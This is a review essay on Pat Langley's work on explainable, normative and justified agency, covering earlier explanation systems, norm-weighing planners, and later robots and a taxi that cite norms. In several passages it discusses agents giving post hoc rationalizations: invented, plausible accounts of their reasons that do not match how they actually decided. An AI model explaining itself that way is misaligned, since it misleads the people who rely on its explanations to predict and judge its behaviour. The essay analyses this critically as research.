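# Pat Langley on explainable, normative and justified agency in AI

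## Langley's earlier work on agents that explain their plans

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous system, such as a robot or a self-driving car, to give reasons for its actions when asked. The cognitive scientist and AI researcher Pat Langley and three colleagues coined the term in 2017, and other researchers have since adopted it. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) used the term justified agency for the combined ability to follow society's norms and explain one's activities in terms of them. Both proposals build on decades of work on programs that plan and programs that explain their actions afterwards.

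Langley began with programs for scientific discovery. The publication list in ML Anthology's *Langley, Pat* includes BACON, a 1977 program that discovers empirical laws, and successors that rediscovered parts of physics. The biography printed with his talk *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* lists him as founding editor of the journals *Machine Learning* (1986) and *Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2012). He works in a tradition of building agents from explicit goals, plans and memories that a researcher can read. These agents are usually built inside a cognitive architecture, a framework of memories and processes that stays fixed while the knowledge in it changes from task to task.

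Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a parcel from the post office before noon. The robot is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over time to achieve goals. Its goal is to have the parcel home by noon, and its plan is the series of steps it works out in advance: go out, follow the pavement, collect the parcel and come back. It may also have the goal of keeping a quarter of its battery in reserve. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values a goal or an outcome. If the parcel has a utility of 10 and the reserve 3, the robot goes even if the trip will cut into the reserve. A norm is a rule of the surrounding society, whether a law, an order, a custom or a moral principle. Here the law might ban robots from the cycle lane, even though it is the quickest route. The decision trace records the options the robot considered (lane and pavement), how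 it rated them and why it chose the pavement. If the owner asks why the errand took forty minutes, the robot can use the trace to answer.

### Explanation in earlier systems

Developers of expert systems, which drew conclusions from large sets of hand-written rules, faced demands for explanations early on. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso recount in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004) that doctors would not accept the diagnoses of programs such as Mycin on faith, so the developers made the programs show how they had reached them. The simplest way was to replay the chain of inferences. According to Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), such replays tended to fail because they were full of programming detail and left out the reasons for the rules. They also explained only a single conclusion, whereas a robot that has been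 out all morning has a series of actions to explain.

Johnson built Debrief to get such a story from TacAir-Soar, a program that simulates a fighter pilot. After a mission, the user picks an event from a summary, such as the pilot starting to use its weapons, and asks for the reason. Debrief reconstructs the situation from memory and reruns the pilot's decision procedure, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that it makes the same choice. It then removes features of the situation one by one and repeats the run each time. If the choice changes, the missing feature mattered. The weapons decision took seven of these altered runs. Two established that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five identified which facts about it mattered, such as its being known to be hostile. The runs also show what the pilot might have done instead, in this case fly closer to the aircraft.

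Debrief builds its explanations after the event, but they still depend on the procedure that made the decision, because it cites a feature only if removing that feature changes the outcome. Johnson points out that if the simulated pilot acted because something was absent, Debrief may miss it. The program could describe or explain 66 types of event with a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried it and found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behavior. They also kept wanting to ask about the beliefs mentioned in its answers, so Johnson added a type of question for that. These trials were meant to guide development, and he reports no scores from them.

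Ten years later van Lent and colleagues put an explanation feature into Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player commands an infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers and plans the mission in a table that gives each platoon a task in each phase. The software breaks every task into smaller ones. For example, it turns an order to clear a building into orders for one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault, then divides the assault by floor and room. The game logs these steps. In the review after the mission, the player can stop the replay, click on a soldier and choose among five fixed questions about the platoon's mission, mission status, organization, numbers and ammunition. The software answers by filling in sentence templates from the log.

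The designers had at first offered questions about squads and smaller teams as well, but they removed them, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons and partly because the answers exposed behavior that did not match Army doctrine. The explanations were also shallow. The game could report that a squad secures the perimeter before the assault begins, but it had no information about why the squad must do this first. Van Lent and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to have the program work out its behavior from first principles with an automated planner. It could then answer "why" by retracing its planning, and its explanations would match its behavior because both came from the same source. An Army evaluation in 2003 found that 60 percent of soldiers rated the game's training value as high, but it did not test the explanations, so how much they helped users remained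 unknown.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, named these two military systems as the most relevant earlier work. They credited both with answering counterfactual questions, which ask what the agent would have done if things had been different. They were right about Debrief but wrong about Full Spectrum Command, whose developers state that it performs no "what if" simulations. Langley repeated the error in 2019. The 2017 paper's main criticism, that neither program had to explain a plan it had made, is correct because the simulated pilot and soldiers applied ready-made knowledge as events unfolded.

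### The 2017 proposal

In the two-page 2017 paper, Langley and colleagues pose a challenge but present no program or experiment. They assume an agent that plans by searching through possible courses of action, carries out its plans and adapts them when necessary. It starts with complex objectives that take extended activity to reach, and with background knowledge about the relevant categories, relations and activities. It must produce records of the decisions it makes while planning, acting and monitoring; summaries of its mental and physical activities in terms that people can follow; and understandable answers to questions about specific choices. Their example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission with little or no human contact, then attends a debriefing where it summarizes the mission and answers a supervisor's questions. They expect this to be much harder than explaining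 choices one at a time, as a program that recommends films might do.

An agent needs four abilities to meet the challenge:

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
- It can report the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the occasion requires, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
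- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it should also propose what would have been better in hindsight, and discuss what it would have done in other situations.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever notation it uses internally.

For the first of these, the robot with the parcel has to mention the cycle lane, the time it expected to save there and why it rejected that route. Saying that it took the pavement because the pavement leads to the post office is not enough. Van Lent and colleagues' system could partly do the second. Debrief could answer some of the questions about other situations, but it had no plan of its own that events could depart from.

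Langley and colleagues then set out three things such an agent needs. The first is a set of representations to use in its explanations. These include concepts that describe states and actions in human terms, larger structures for plans and records of their execution, and a notation for the choices that came up during the search, the selections made and the criteria applied. They expect both symbols and numbers at every level. The second is an episodic memory of its own experiences, which holds the states, actions and values it considered while planning, what happened during execution, the anomalies that led it to revise the plan, and its reasons for choosing some alternatives over others. They compare the contents to the "think-aloud protocols" that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems, except that the agent stores them for later use. The third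 is a way to answer questions from this memory. The agent must understand at least a restricted form of English, turn the question into a search of the memory, and report the result intelligibly, and either side should be able to ask for clarification.

Debrief stores situations and works out the reasons for its decisions later by experiment, whereas the 2017 agent records its reasons as it decides. Recording them makes sense for an agent that searches among many plans, because someone may ask about any of the rejected plans, which have no visible effects in the world. This requires a great deal of storage, and the paper gives no estimate of how much.

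An agent might have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so Langley and colleagues also proposed ways to measure the quality of its explanations. People would rate how suitable and clear its answers are, and how much they trust it. A more objective test would be whether people who have talked with the agent can predict what it will do in new situations. This test looks the most informative, because a fluent account that has little to do with the real decision could earn high ratings and trust but would be of little help in predicting what the agent does next. None of these measures compares the answer directly with the trace, although an agent built to this design would have the trace available.

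Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements, but they thought the time was right to develop one because methods already existed for planning, monitoring execution, answering questions in conversation and storing episodic memories. These methods still had to be integrated. They added that the recent emphasis on statistical learning had made explanation harder, and that this problem deserved special attention.

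### PUG, a planner that weighs its goals

PUG (Planning with Utilities and Goals), which Langley and four colleagues had described in 2016, was already a candidate for the planning part. It is an architecture for agents that move about in physical space. Langley and Katz (2022), in *Motion Planning and Continuous Control in a Unified Cognitive Architecture*, review the original version before they extend it. That version has three kinds of long-term knowledge. Concepts define relations, such as being at an object or facing it, in terms of measured distances and angles. Motives specify when a relation is desirable or undesirable and calculate its value in the current situation. Skills describe activities, such as turning or moving forward, and include equations for carrying them out. When applied to particular objects, these produce the agent's beliefs, its goals with their utilities, and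 its intentions.

PUG plans by mentally simulating its skills. For each skill, it calculates step by step where the robot would go, which beliefs would hold, and their utility. This produces a trajectory with utilities attached. A search procedure joins these trajectories into candidate plans and uses the plans' scores to decide which to develop further. According to Langley, the overall score is a weighted sum across goals, so a plan can gain on one goal and lose on another. If placing a sensor at a distant site added 8 to a plan's score, but the only route there passed so close to a danger area that it subtracted 11, including the site would lower the score by 3, and the agent would leave it out.

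The 2016 team tested PUG on ten missions in which a robot delivered sensors to target sites among danger areas, refueling at depots on the way. In some missions, PUG abandoned a goal because the side effects would have offset the benefit. A commander might well ask about such a decision, and one of the 2017 paper's opening examples is a military robot that drops a high-priority goal. Langley and Katz note that PUG could not yet turn and move forward at the same time, or allow for friction and wind, but these limits on motor control matter little for explanation. A later version alternated between planning, acting and monitoring, and made a new plan when it detected an anomaly.

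PUG embeds each plan in the search tree that produced it, together with the utilities of the simulated steps. It therefore already has the alternatives, their scores and the winner, which make up much of what a decision trace requires. The architecture still had to keep this material after the mission and find the relevant part when someone asked. Langley presents explanation and the following of norms as planned extensions to PUG in the abstract of his talk, so the ten missions are evidence that it can weigh goals against one another, but not of how well it would explain the result.

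### Moral judgment as ordinary cognition

Langley had worked on norms before PUG. In *Exploring Moral Reasoning in a Cognitive Architecture* (2011), Wayne Iba and Langley examined moral behavior in ICARUS, the architecture from which PUG descends. They came to see morality as a special case of everyday cognition, in which an agent reasons about right and wrong with the same memories and processes it uses for everything else. Other researchers in machine ethics had built new representations and mechanisms specifically for moral judgment.

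The program bears on an old division in ethics between theories that judge an action by whether it obeys a rule and those that judge it by how good its results are. Programmers tend to write the former as logical rules and the latter as numerical scores. Langley credits the 2011 work with showing how these two forms, which look incompatible, both fit an architecture that attaches numbers to the structures its rules produce. In such an architecture, a rule might classify taking a loaf without paying as theft, and a number attached to that conclusion would set how heavily theft counts against the agent's hunger. PUG similarly uses concepts to recognize situations and motives to weigh them.

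Liu, Langley and Meadows followed the 2011 work with *A Computational Account of Complex Moral Judgement*, presented in 2013 at the annual meeting of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. Langley describes both as attempts to treat moral reasoning as everyday thought. Neither aimed to choose among moral theories.

Support for the idea that moral judgment needs no mechanisms of its own comes from demonstrations on chosen scenarios, and work on moral reasoning in cognitive architectures has stayed small in scale. Hajdas (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, reviewed nine implemented systems and found that no two used the same architecture and none used a standard benchmark. Most of the agents chose among a few options that their programmers had written in advance. Such small examples make it hard to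 settle whether the idea is correct, but it is useful for building agents that must account for their decisions, because an agent that weighs norms along with its goals can record both in the same decision trace.

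## The 2019 paper and its hypothesis

The main example in Langley's 2019 paper is a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, though he is careful not to hit other cars or lose control on the turns. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so getting to the hospital quickly mattered more than traffic laws or politeness to other drivers. People can defend themselves this way even after violating serious norms, and Langley wants artificial agents to have the same ability.

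This defense consists almost entirely of norms. The driver cites the laws and customs he broke and the principle that saving a life takes precedence over nearly everything else. He mentions personal goals, such as avoiding a collision, only because a crash would have kept his friend from the hospital.

The paper is a proposal and reports no program or experiment. Langley presented it as a "Blue Sky" talk at the 2019 AAAI conference, in a track where established researchers gave what AAAI called "a big picture view", in contrast to regular papers on specific contributions. According to Wright (2019), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-19*, the Blue Sky talks were meant to interest researchers in new problems, applications and methods, and Langley's won first place.

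### Three definitions

Langley defines the three abilities as follows:

- A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request.
- A system has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society to the extent possible.
- A system has justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms.

A self-driving car shows the first ability when it says it took a route because it was fairly short and had few traffic lights. It shows the second when it keeps to the speed limit and moves over to let faster cars pass. Langley's example of the third is a pedestrian who says he took an indirect path to avoid walking across a neighbor's lawn. The words "to the extent possible" allow for cases like the hospital drive, in which the driver cannot both obey the traffic laws and do all he can to save his friend.

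"Justified" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Letia and Groza (2013) point out in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* that explaining an illegal act often does not justify it. A car that meets Langley's definition explains its driving in terms of norms, but its listeners may still conclude that it chose wrongly.

### Which explanations count

Langley accepts only explanations that give genuine insight into why an agent acted. He rejects post hoc rationalization, a plausible story made up afterwards, which designers could settle for if nobody can interpret the agent's decision procedure. He concludes that agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate. He thinks many established AI methods qualify, but that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". A policy maps situations to actions,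 and an opaque one gives the action without reasons that a person could read.

Langley says little in defense of this position, but an example shows why it matters for norms in particular. Suppose a second driver runs red lights every day and one evening happens to have a sick friend in the car. He could give the same defense as the first driver, and it would sound just as plausible, but it would be false because he would have run the lights anyway. Anyone who believed him would wrongly expect him to stop at red lights the next day.

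The step from genuine explanations to transparent decision procedures is less secure. Johnson's Debrief reruns a decision with features of the situation removed, which does not require anyone to read the procedure itself. A similar experiment on an opaque policy might show that it ran the light because of the passenger's condition, but not which alternatives it weighed, if any. In the next paper in the same track, *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) accept opaque systems as they are and try to construct explanations for them, starting with individual decisions.

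Langley also prefers explanations of whole plans to explanations of single actions. He predicts that people will find plan explanations more familiar and easier to understand, though he cites no data on this. In the hospital drive, a reason for running one red light makes little sense until the listener knows where the car is going. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. They write that current methods that identify which features of a situation led to an action do not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective.

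Another choice is whether to express what the agent wants as goals or as numbers. Goals give a chain of actions an explicit end point, and numbers show how the agent handled trade-offs. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued that goals alone are not enough for choosing actions, but that numeric utilities lack many of goals' computational advantages. Langley favors combining the two, as in his planner PUG.

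### Representing norms

A norm can specify which actions an agent should or should not take in certain situations, or it can assign values to the states that result. Iba and Langley had combined these two approaches, rules and results, in ICARUS, and Langley cites 1991 experiments by Spranca, Minsk and Baron suggesting that people mix them too. The distinction doesn't depend on notation, since a logical rule can also describe a forbidden state and a numerical function can assign a value to an action.

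Langley lists four open issues for research on normative agents:

- **Conditional values.** Some norms apply only in certain contexts, and their importance can vary with the situation. Driving on a sidewalk is worse at noon, when it is full of people, than at three in the morning.
- **Trade-offs among norms.** When norms conflict, the agent must compare their values and select the plan with the better overall score.
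- **Mitigating factors.** Some circumstances make a violation more acceptable without making it less serious.
- **Domain-independent norms.** Some norms apply almost everywhere, such as being sensitive to other people's concerns and not causing them unnecessary emotional harm. To follow these, an agent has to represent what other people believe and feel, and combine such abstract constraints with concrete ones like a speed limit.

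### The hospital drive in numbers

Langley gives no numbers for the hospital drive, so those below are an invented illustration. Suppose a self-driving car has to make the trip. It adds up the utilities that a plan earns on the car's goals, then subtracts a penalty for each norm violation. The penalties are 3 for each stretch of speeding, 6 for each red light, 15 for driving on a sidewalk and 1 for cutting in front of another car. A fast route involves four stretches of speeding (12), three red lights (18), one sidewalk (15) and two cut-ins (2), for a total of 47. The car considers three plans:

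| Plan | Journey time | Passenger's survival | Avoiding collisions | Norm violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every law | 24 minutes | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Fast route, slowing at junctions | 13 minutes | 100 | 25 | −47 | 78 |
| Fast route, never slowing | 12 minutes | 105 | 0 | −47 | 58 |

The car chooses the second plan, which scores 8 points more than obeying every law. The plan gains 60 points for the passenger but loses 5 for the higher risk of a collision and 47 for the violations. The table and this comparison together form the decision trace.

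Langley divides the work of explanation into four steps: generating the trace, storing it, retrieving it and communicating the answer. The car must index the stored trace so that it can retrieve the relevant part when asked about the sidewalk, in this case the chosen plan and the lawful alternative. Its answer should contain no more detail than necessary. The car can leave out the two cut-ins, which account for only 2 points, and report the largest differences: "My passenger's life was in danger, and obeying the traffic laws would have taken eleven minutes longer. I judged the delay to be worse than the violations."

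The same trace shows why the car slowed at junctions. Never slowing would have saved one minute, worth 5 points, but lost 25 points for safety. The car can also work out what it would have done for a passenger with a sprained ankle. If arriving in 13 minutes were worth 12 points and arriving in 24 minutes were worth 10, the lawful plan would score 40 and the careful fast one −10, so the car would have obeyed the law.

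Other questions are about plans that are not in the trace. Someone might ask why the car did not choose a plan that ran the red lights but stayed off the sidewalk. An honest answer would be that it never considered that plan. The car could score the plan now, but presenting the result as its reason at the time would be a post hoc rationalization.

A weighted sum also lets enough small considerations outweigh a large one. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) adopts Langley's definition of justified agency and also uses weighted sums, but it adds priority levels so that no number of lower-priority rules can justify breaking a higher-priority one.

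Mitigating factors are harder to accommodate. In Langley's words, they make a violation "no less serious but more acceptable", but the formula has a single penalty for both seriousness and acceptability. Suppose a programmer decides that an emergency makes running a red light more acceptable, and cuts the penalty from 6 to 2. The car will then run lights to save a few seconds, and its trace will list these as minor offenses, even though pedestrians are in as much danger as before. If the programmer leaves the penalty at 6, the trace will show 18 penalty points for the car's three red lights, the same as for a joyrider, and will not record that the car had an excuse.

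One remedy would be to store two numbers for each violation, its seriousness and a discount for the circumstances. With a discount of one half, the three red lights would stay in the trace as 18 points but count as only 9 when the car chooses a plan. However, the emergency has already raised the value of arriving quickly, so the discount would count the emergency twice. The car could instead apply the discount only when it answers questions, but then explaining a plan would require a number that choosing the plan does not. Langley leaves the representation of mitigating factors to future research.

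### The sufficiency hypothesis

Langley's central claim, the sufficiency hypothesis, is that any system with explainable agency and normative agency will also have justified agency. He means that once researchers have built what the first two abilities need, they will require "no additional structures or processes" for the third.

The claim rests on the idea that norms are a kind of declarative goal, which the agent stores as an explicit description of what to achieve or avoid. Planning systems already use trajectory goals, which must hold along the way and not just at the end, and "stay off the sidewalk" has this form. The table lists penalties for violations alongside the utilities of the goals, so a program that picks out the largest differences between two plans can report a norm as easily as a goal. The principle of saving a life is a norm, and the table already includes it as a goal.

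Langley anticipates the obvious objection that the hypothesis is true by definition, since an agent that follows norms and can give its reasons should be able to give norms as its reasons. He replies that justified agency by definition involves both explaining decisions and reasoning about norms, but the definition does not imply that these two abilities are enough.

Whether this reply works depends on the version of the hypothesis. Langley's definition of normative agency requires only that the agent's behavior conform to norms. A delivery robot might stay out of the cycle lane, as the law requires, simply because its map does not show cycle lanes. It follows the norm and can truthfully explain that it took the shortest route on its map, but it cannot explain its choice in terms of the law. Taken literally, then, the hypothesis is false. Philosophers similarly distinguish acting for reasons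 from merely acting in accordance with them. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), skeptics deny that current AI systems are moral agents partly on the grounds that these systems do not act for reasons.

In his closing remarks, Langley restates the hypothesis for systems that use norms to make decisions. The restatement excludes the robot with the incomplete map, but it also makes the objection much stronger. If norms are among the agent's reasons, an agent that can give its reasons can give those norms. An agent that left them out would not have full explainable agency.

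What remains is the engineering claim, which could turn out to be false. Researchers might build an explanation facility that works well for ordinary goals, add norms to the same agent, and find that the facility cannot cope with them. Langley lists several ways this could happen:

- Agency may be more complex than he assumes, and norms may demand richer forms of explanation.
- Planning with norms may require reasoning beyond what goals and utilities need.
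- Questions about norms may call for new kinds of answers.
- Norms may differ from goals in ways that require separate extensions to the architecture, and these could interact unexpectedly.

The hospital drive already raises doubts about the claim on two of these points. First, a discount for mitigating factors that applied only when the car answered questions would be an additional structure. Second, a listener might ask the car why a life should outweigh a red light, and the trace contains the numbers but no reason for them. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a normative explanation is a true answer to why something has its normative features, for example why an act is wrong. The trace explains only why the car chose its route. Langley's definition does not clearly require the car to defend its norms, but people who ask for a justification often want that too.

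Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, cast doubt on whether human norms resemble weighted goals. Without assuming numerical rewards or preferences, they account for how norms vary with context and how automatically people follow them. They also distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones, which they associate with long-term memory. A driver who keeps a customary distance from the car ahead out of habit may never weigh that custom against anything, and an agent that worked the same way would not record the custom in its trace. Designers can give an artificial agent explicit norms whether or not people have them, so this does not refute Langley, but it suggests that the informal customs of driving will be harder to write down than its laws.

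### The proposed experiments

Langley suggests testing the hypothesis in simulation. His first candidate is city driving, which involves goals, laws, customs and moral principles at once. In 2007 he and three colleagues described a simulated city, built on a commercial game engine, with multi-lane roads, traffic signals, buildings, pedestrians and many vehicles. He adds any sufficiently rich driving simulator would do. His other candidate is RoboCup Rescue, a simulation in which several agents get people out of a disaster area. An agent could justify its actions afterward by citing both its task and social norms. He considers most computer games less suitable because they emphasize the goals of individual agents.

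Researchers now have better-established options. Atasever, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-driving cars*, name CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Dataset as the leading benchmarks for software that plans a vehicle's motion. To test Langley's hypothesis with them, researchers would still have to write scenarios in which norms conflict, and questions for the car to answer. Langley expects this work to take much of the effort.

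The experiments would be lesion studies, which compare a system's behavior with and without some of its parts. Langley and Messina (2004), in *Experimental Studies of Integrated Cognitive Systems*, had discussed how to run experiments on systems with many interacting components, whose behavior depends on their task and knowledge as well as their design. To test the 2019 hypothesis, researchers would add two extensions to an existing agent architecture, one that lets the agent explain its activities afterwards and one that lets norms guide its behavior. After demonstrating each on its own, they would combine them and ask the agent to explain decisions that involved norms.

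In the hospital drive, an agent with only the explanation extension might take the fast route and cite the time saved. An agent with only the norm extension would weigh the violations but could not discuss them. If the combined agent cited both the danger to the passenger and the laws it broke, with no further programming, the result would support the hypothesis. If it chose sensibly but left the laws out of its answer, researchers would look for the cause and extend the architecture. They must first show that the explanation facility works on ordinary goals, because otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss any failure by saying the agent never had explainable agency.

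Langley wants the combined agent to give "acceptable normative explanations", but he does not say who decides what is acceptable. The measures from the 2017 paper could help, especially whether people can predict the agent's behavior after talking with it. Success with one architecture would also be weak evidence for a claim about all intelligent systems, particularly if the architecture had been designed to represent norms as weighted goals. Scenarios with mitigating factors, or with norms about other people's feelings, would be more demanding tests, because in those cases norms seem least like ordinary goals.

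Langley's more ambitious standard for the distant future is that self-driving cars defend themselves in civil suits and military robots win courts martial over their actions in combat. This goes well beyond the sufficiency hypothesis. A court would judge for itself how much a red light or a life matters, so a car could report its reasons accurately and still lose. It might also win with a persuasive but invented story, unless the court could check the story against the decision trace.

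## Systems that follow norms and explain themselves, 2019 to 2026

The term explainable agency appears to have spread more widely than justified agency. Research on explainable agency was already growing when Langley's 2019 paper appeared. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) reviewed 62 papers on agents and robots that explain their behavior. The number of these papers published each year rose from 2 in 2009 to 18 in 2018. Anjomshoae and colleagues identified seven purposes for the explanations, including transparency, trust, collaboration and debugging, but showing that an agent had followed a norm was not one of them.

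In 2021, Langley gave one of the four invited talks at AAAI's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*. None of the accepted papers has "norm" in its title, and many are about explaining classifiers and other learned models. He also wrote the opening chapter, "From Explainable to Justified Agency", of Routledge's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, edited by Silvia Tulli and David Aha. The book's description of explainable agency closely matches the 2017 proposal. The other six chapters cover subjects such as reinforcement learning, robotics and chess, and only Langley's title mentions justification. His own AAAI papers from 2020 to 2025, as ML Anthology lists them, are about learning, planning and scientific discovery.

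Other researchers have nevertheless built systems that bear on the sufficiency hypothesis, some of them without citing Langley.

### A shopping robot with two rules

Kasenberg and colleagues, at Tufts University, write that their program puts Langley's definition of justified agency into practice. In their test scenario, a robot goes shopping for an owner who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for only one of them, but it could walk out without paying. The robot has two rules, written in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always (G) or eventually (F):

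- ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave the store while holding an object that you have not bought.
- ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o)): leave the store while holding every object.

The symbol ⟨o⟩ means that the planner counts the objects for which a rule fails, and this count is the cost of breaking the rule. The rule against stealing has the higher priority. The robot therefore minimizes the number of stolen objects first, and considers the number left behind only when two plans are equal on theft. The main options compare as follows:

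| Course of action | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The first two options tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses.

Afterwards the robot can list its rules, its actions and the rules it broke. It answers "why" questions with contrastive explanations, which give the reason for doing one thing rather than another. If someone asks why it did not leave with everything, the program finds the best course of action that would have allowed this, paying for the watch and stealing the glasses, and compares it with what the robot did. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules. If the user asks for more detail, it describes the alternative and identifies the theft as the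 worse violation.

The robot also says when it had no particular reason for a choice. When asked why it bought the glasses, it answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, since the watch would have done equally well. If a question assumes something false, such as "Why did you buy nothing?", the robot corrects the assumption.

Langley wanted agents to answer from a stored decision trace, whereas this robot works out the alternatives when someone asks. Its answers need not be post hoc rationalizations, because the planner had already compared every course of action possible in its small world and chosen the best. Any alternative a user raises must therefore be worse or equally good under the same rules. A planner such as PUG, which develops only the more promising plans, could not guarantee this.

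Kasenberg and colleagues tested the robot's answers on 89 people recruited online, who read five short transcripts of conversations with it. They compared the full system with two weaker versions. One gave vague answers, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without saying which. The other gave the same content as the full system but left the rules in something close to raw logic. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it makes decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

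The full system scored higher than both weaker versions on the two questions about understanding. On trust, it clearly beat the version with raw logic (p = .004), but its advantage over the version with vague answers was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .060). The paper nonetheless reports its hypothesis about trust as confirmed. The comparison with vague answers matters most for anyone who wants justifications to earn trust, because it isolates the effect of naming the norms and the alternatives. The study also relied on participants' own reports that they understood the robot. It did not check whether they could predict its behavior in a new situation, the test that Langley and his colleagues had proposed in 2017.

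The program's design favors the sufficiency hypothesis. The errand and the prohibition are written in the same language, the planner treats both as rules to satisfy, and the procedure that answers "why" questions has no special part for norms. This is close to what Langley predicted when he suggested treating norms as a kind of goal.

Treating the two alike is a drawback when the robot explains itself, however. When asked which rules it broke, the robot reports that it did not leave the store while holding the watch, which most people would call an unfinished errand. The priorities show that one rule matters more than the other, but nothing in the program marks the first as a norm of society and the second as a request from the owner. The listener has to supply that distinction, which a justification usually depends on.

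The program is a very small example of justified agency, but it does not test the hypothesis, because Kasenberg and colleagues designed the explanations with norms in mind from the start.

A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), describes a robot whose rules the user can change in plain English. The user can ask the robot to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything. The robot answers that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules, and the user can then make the change permanent. This partly meets the 2017 requirement that an agent discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.

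Because of the same feature, a list of violations can differ from an account of reasons. If the user tells the robot after the trip that it must not leave the store, the robot lists leaving as a violation. This is correct under the new rules, but the rule did not exist when the robot left, so it had no influence on the robot's decision. An agent that justifies itself to people whose norms change would need to record which norms were in force when it acted.

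### Why the explanation has to match the decision

In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) defend the principle behind this work, that a robot among people should be able to describe accurately what caused its action, what purpose it served and which norms constrained it. They argue that a reconstruction that merely fits the behavior is not enough, because people use explanations to decide what to expect from the robot next.

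One of their examples is a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a curb ramp to wait for the crossing signal, leaving a student in a wheelchair trapped in the street. The company promised to change the robot's map. The robot had no concept of blocking someone's way, so it could not have considered the norm against doing so or truthfully explained how it had weighed that norm. If such a robot apologized and said it was only trying to help, its words would have no connection to how it chose where to stop. Arnold and colleagues call such explanations "crass and manipulative".

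This supports Langley's rejection of post hoc rationalization, especially for norms. A robot that falsely explains its route may inconvenience someone, but one that falsely appeals to a norm is also asking the listener to excuse its behavior.

Arnold and colleagues use the word "justification" differently from Langley. They write that an explanation that refers to norms still only describes why an action occurred and is not meant to clear the robot of blame. Langley would call the ability to give such explanations justified agency. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* quotes a survey that uses the word in a third way, for an account of why a decision is good, whether or not it describes how the system made the decision. Under the survey's definition, even an invented defense could count as a justification if the action was in fact good. Results about "justification" in AI are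 therefore not automatically relevant to Langley's hypothesis.

The 2021 paper places the shopping program inside DIARC, an architecture for robots that take part in conversations, but keeps the simple shop, where the robot knows everything about its surroundings and its actions always have the expected effects. Users must phrase their questions in specific ways. Arnold and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a decision that depended on probabilities. The hospital drive would require such an explanation, because nobody knows in advance whether the passenger will survive.

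### A taxi with a separate norm module

The shopping robot uses its norms when it plans. Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and adds a separate program to keep it within the norms. Neufeld and van Berkel do this for a simulated taxi in *Normative Narrator* (2026). They do not cite Langley, but their system both enforces norms and explains the resulting behavior.

The taxi uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that lead to more reward. It earns its reward by picking up a passenger in a small maze and delivering them to a destination. Neufeld and van Berkel added rain that can turn into a hurricane, a shelter, and a home that may be at risk of flooding. At each step, the norm module works out which duties each available move would violate, and lets the taxi choose only among the moves with the fewest violations.

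Each violation counts as one, however serious it is. If every remaining move violates a norm, the module can compare the values behind those norms. In this case, it ranks safety above duty (the taxi's ordinary job).

In one example, a passenger wants to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi turns west. The module explains this in two tiers. The first lists the facts, norms and number of violations for each move. The second shows which norms applied and why the reasons for going east were not strong enough. Three moves, including east and west, tie for the fewest violations. Going west violates the duty to the passenger but leads toward the shelter, so the ranking of values breaks the tie in its favor. To produce this conflict, Neufeld and van Berkel removed a norm that normally suspends the duty to reach the destination in an emergency. They did not ask anyone to judge the explanations.

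They trained the taxi for two million steps and then compared its behavior with and without the module. The figures for violations are averages over 100 episodes:

| Measure | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not being in a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading toward safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not being at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading toward the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

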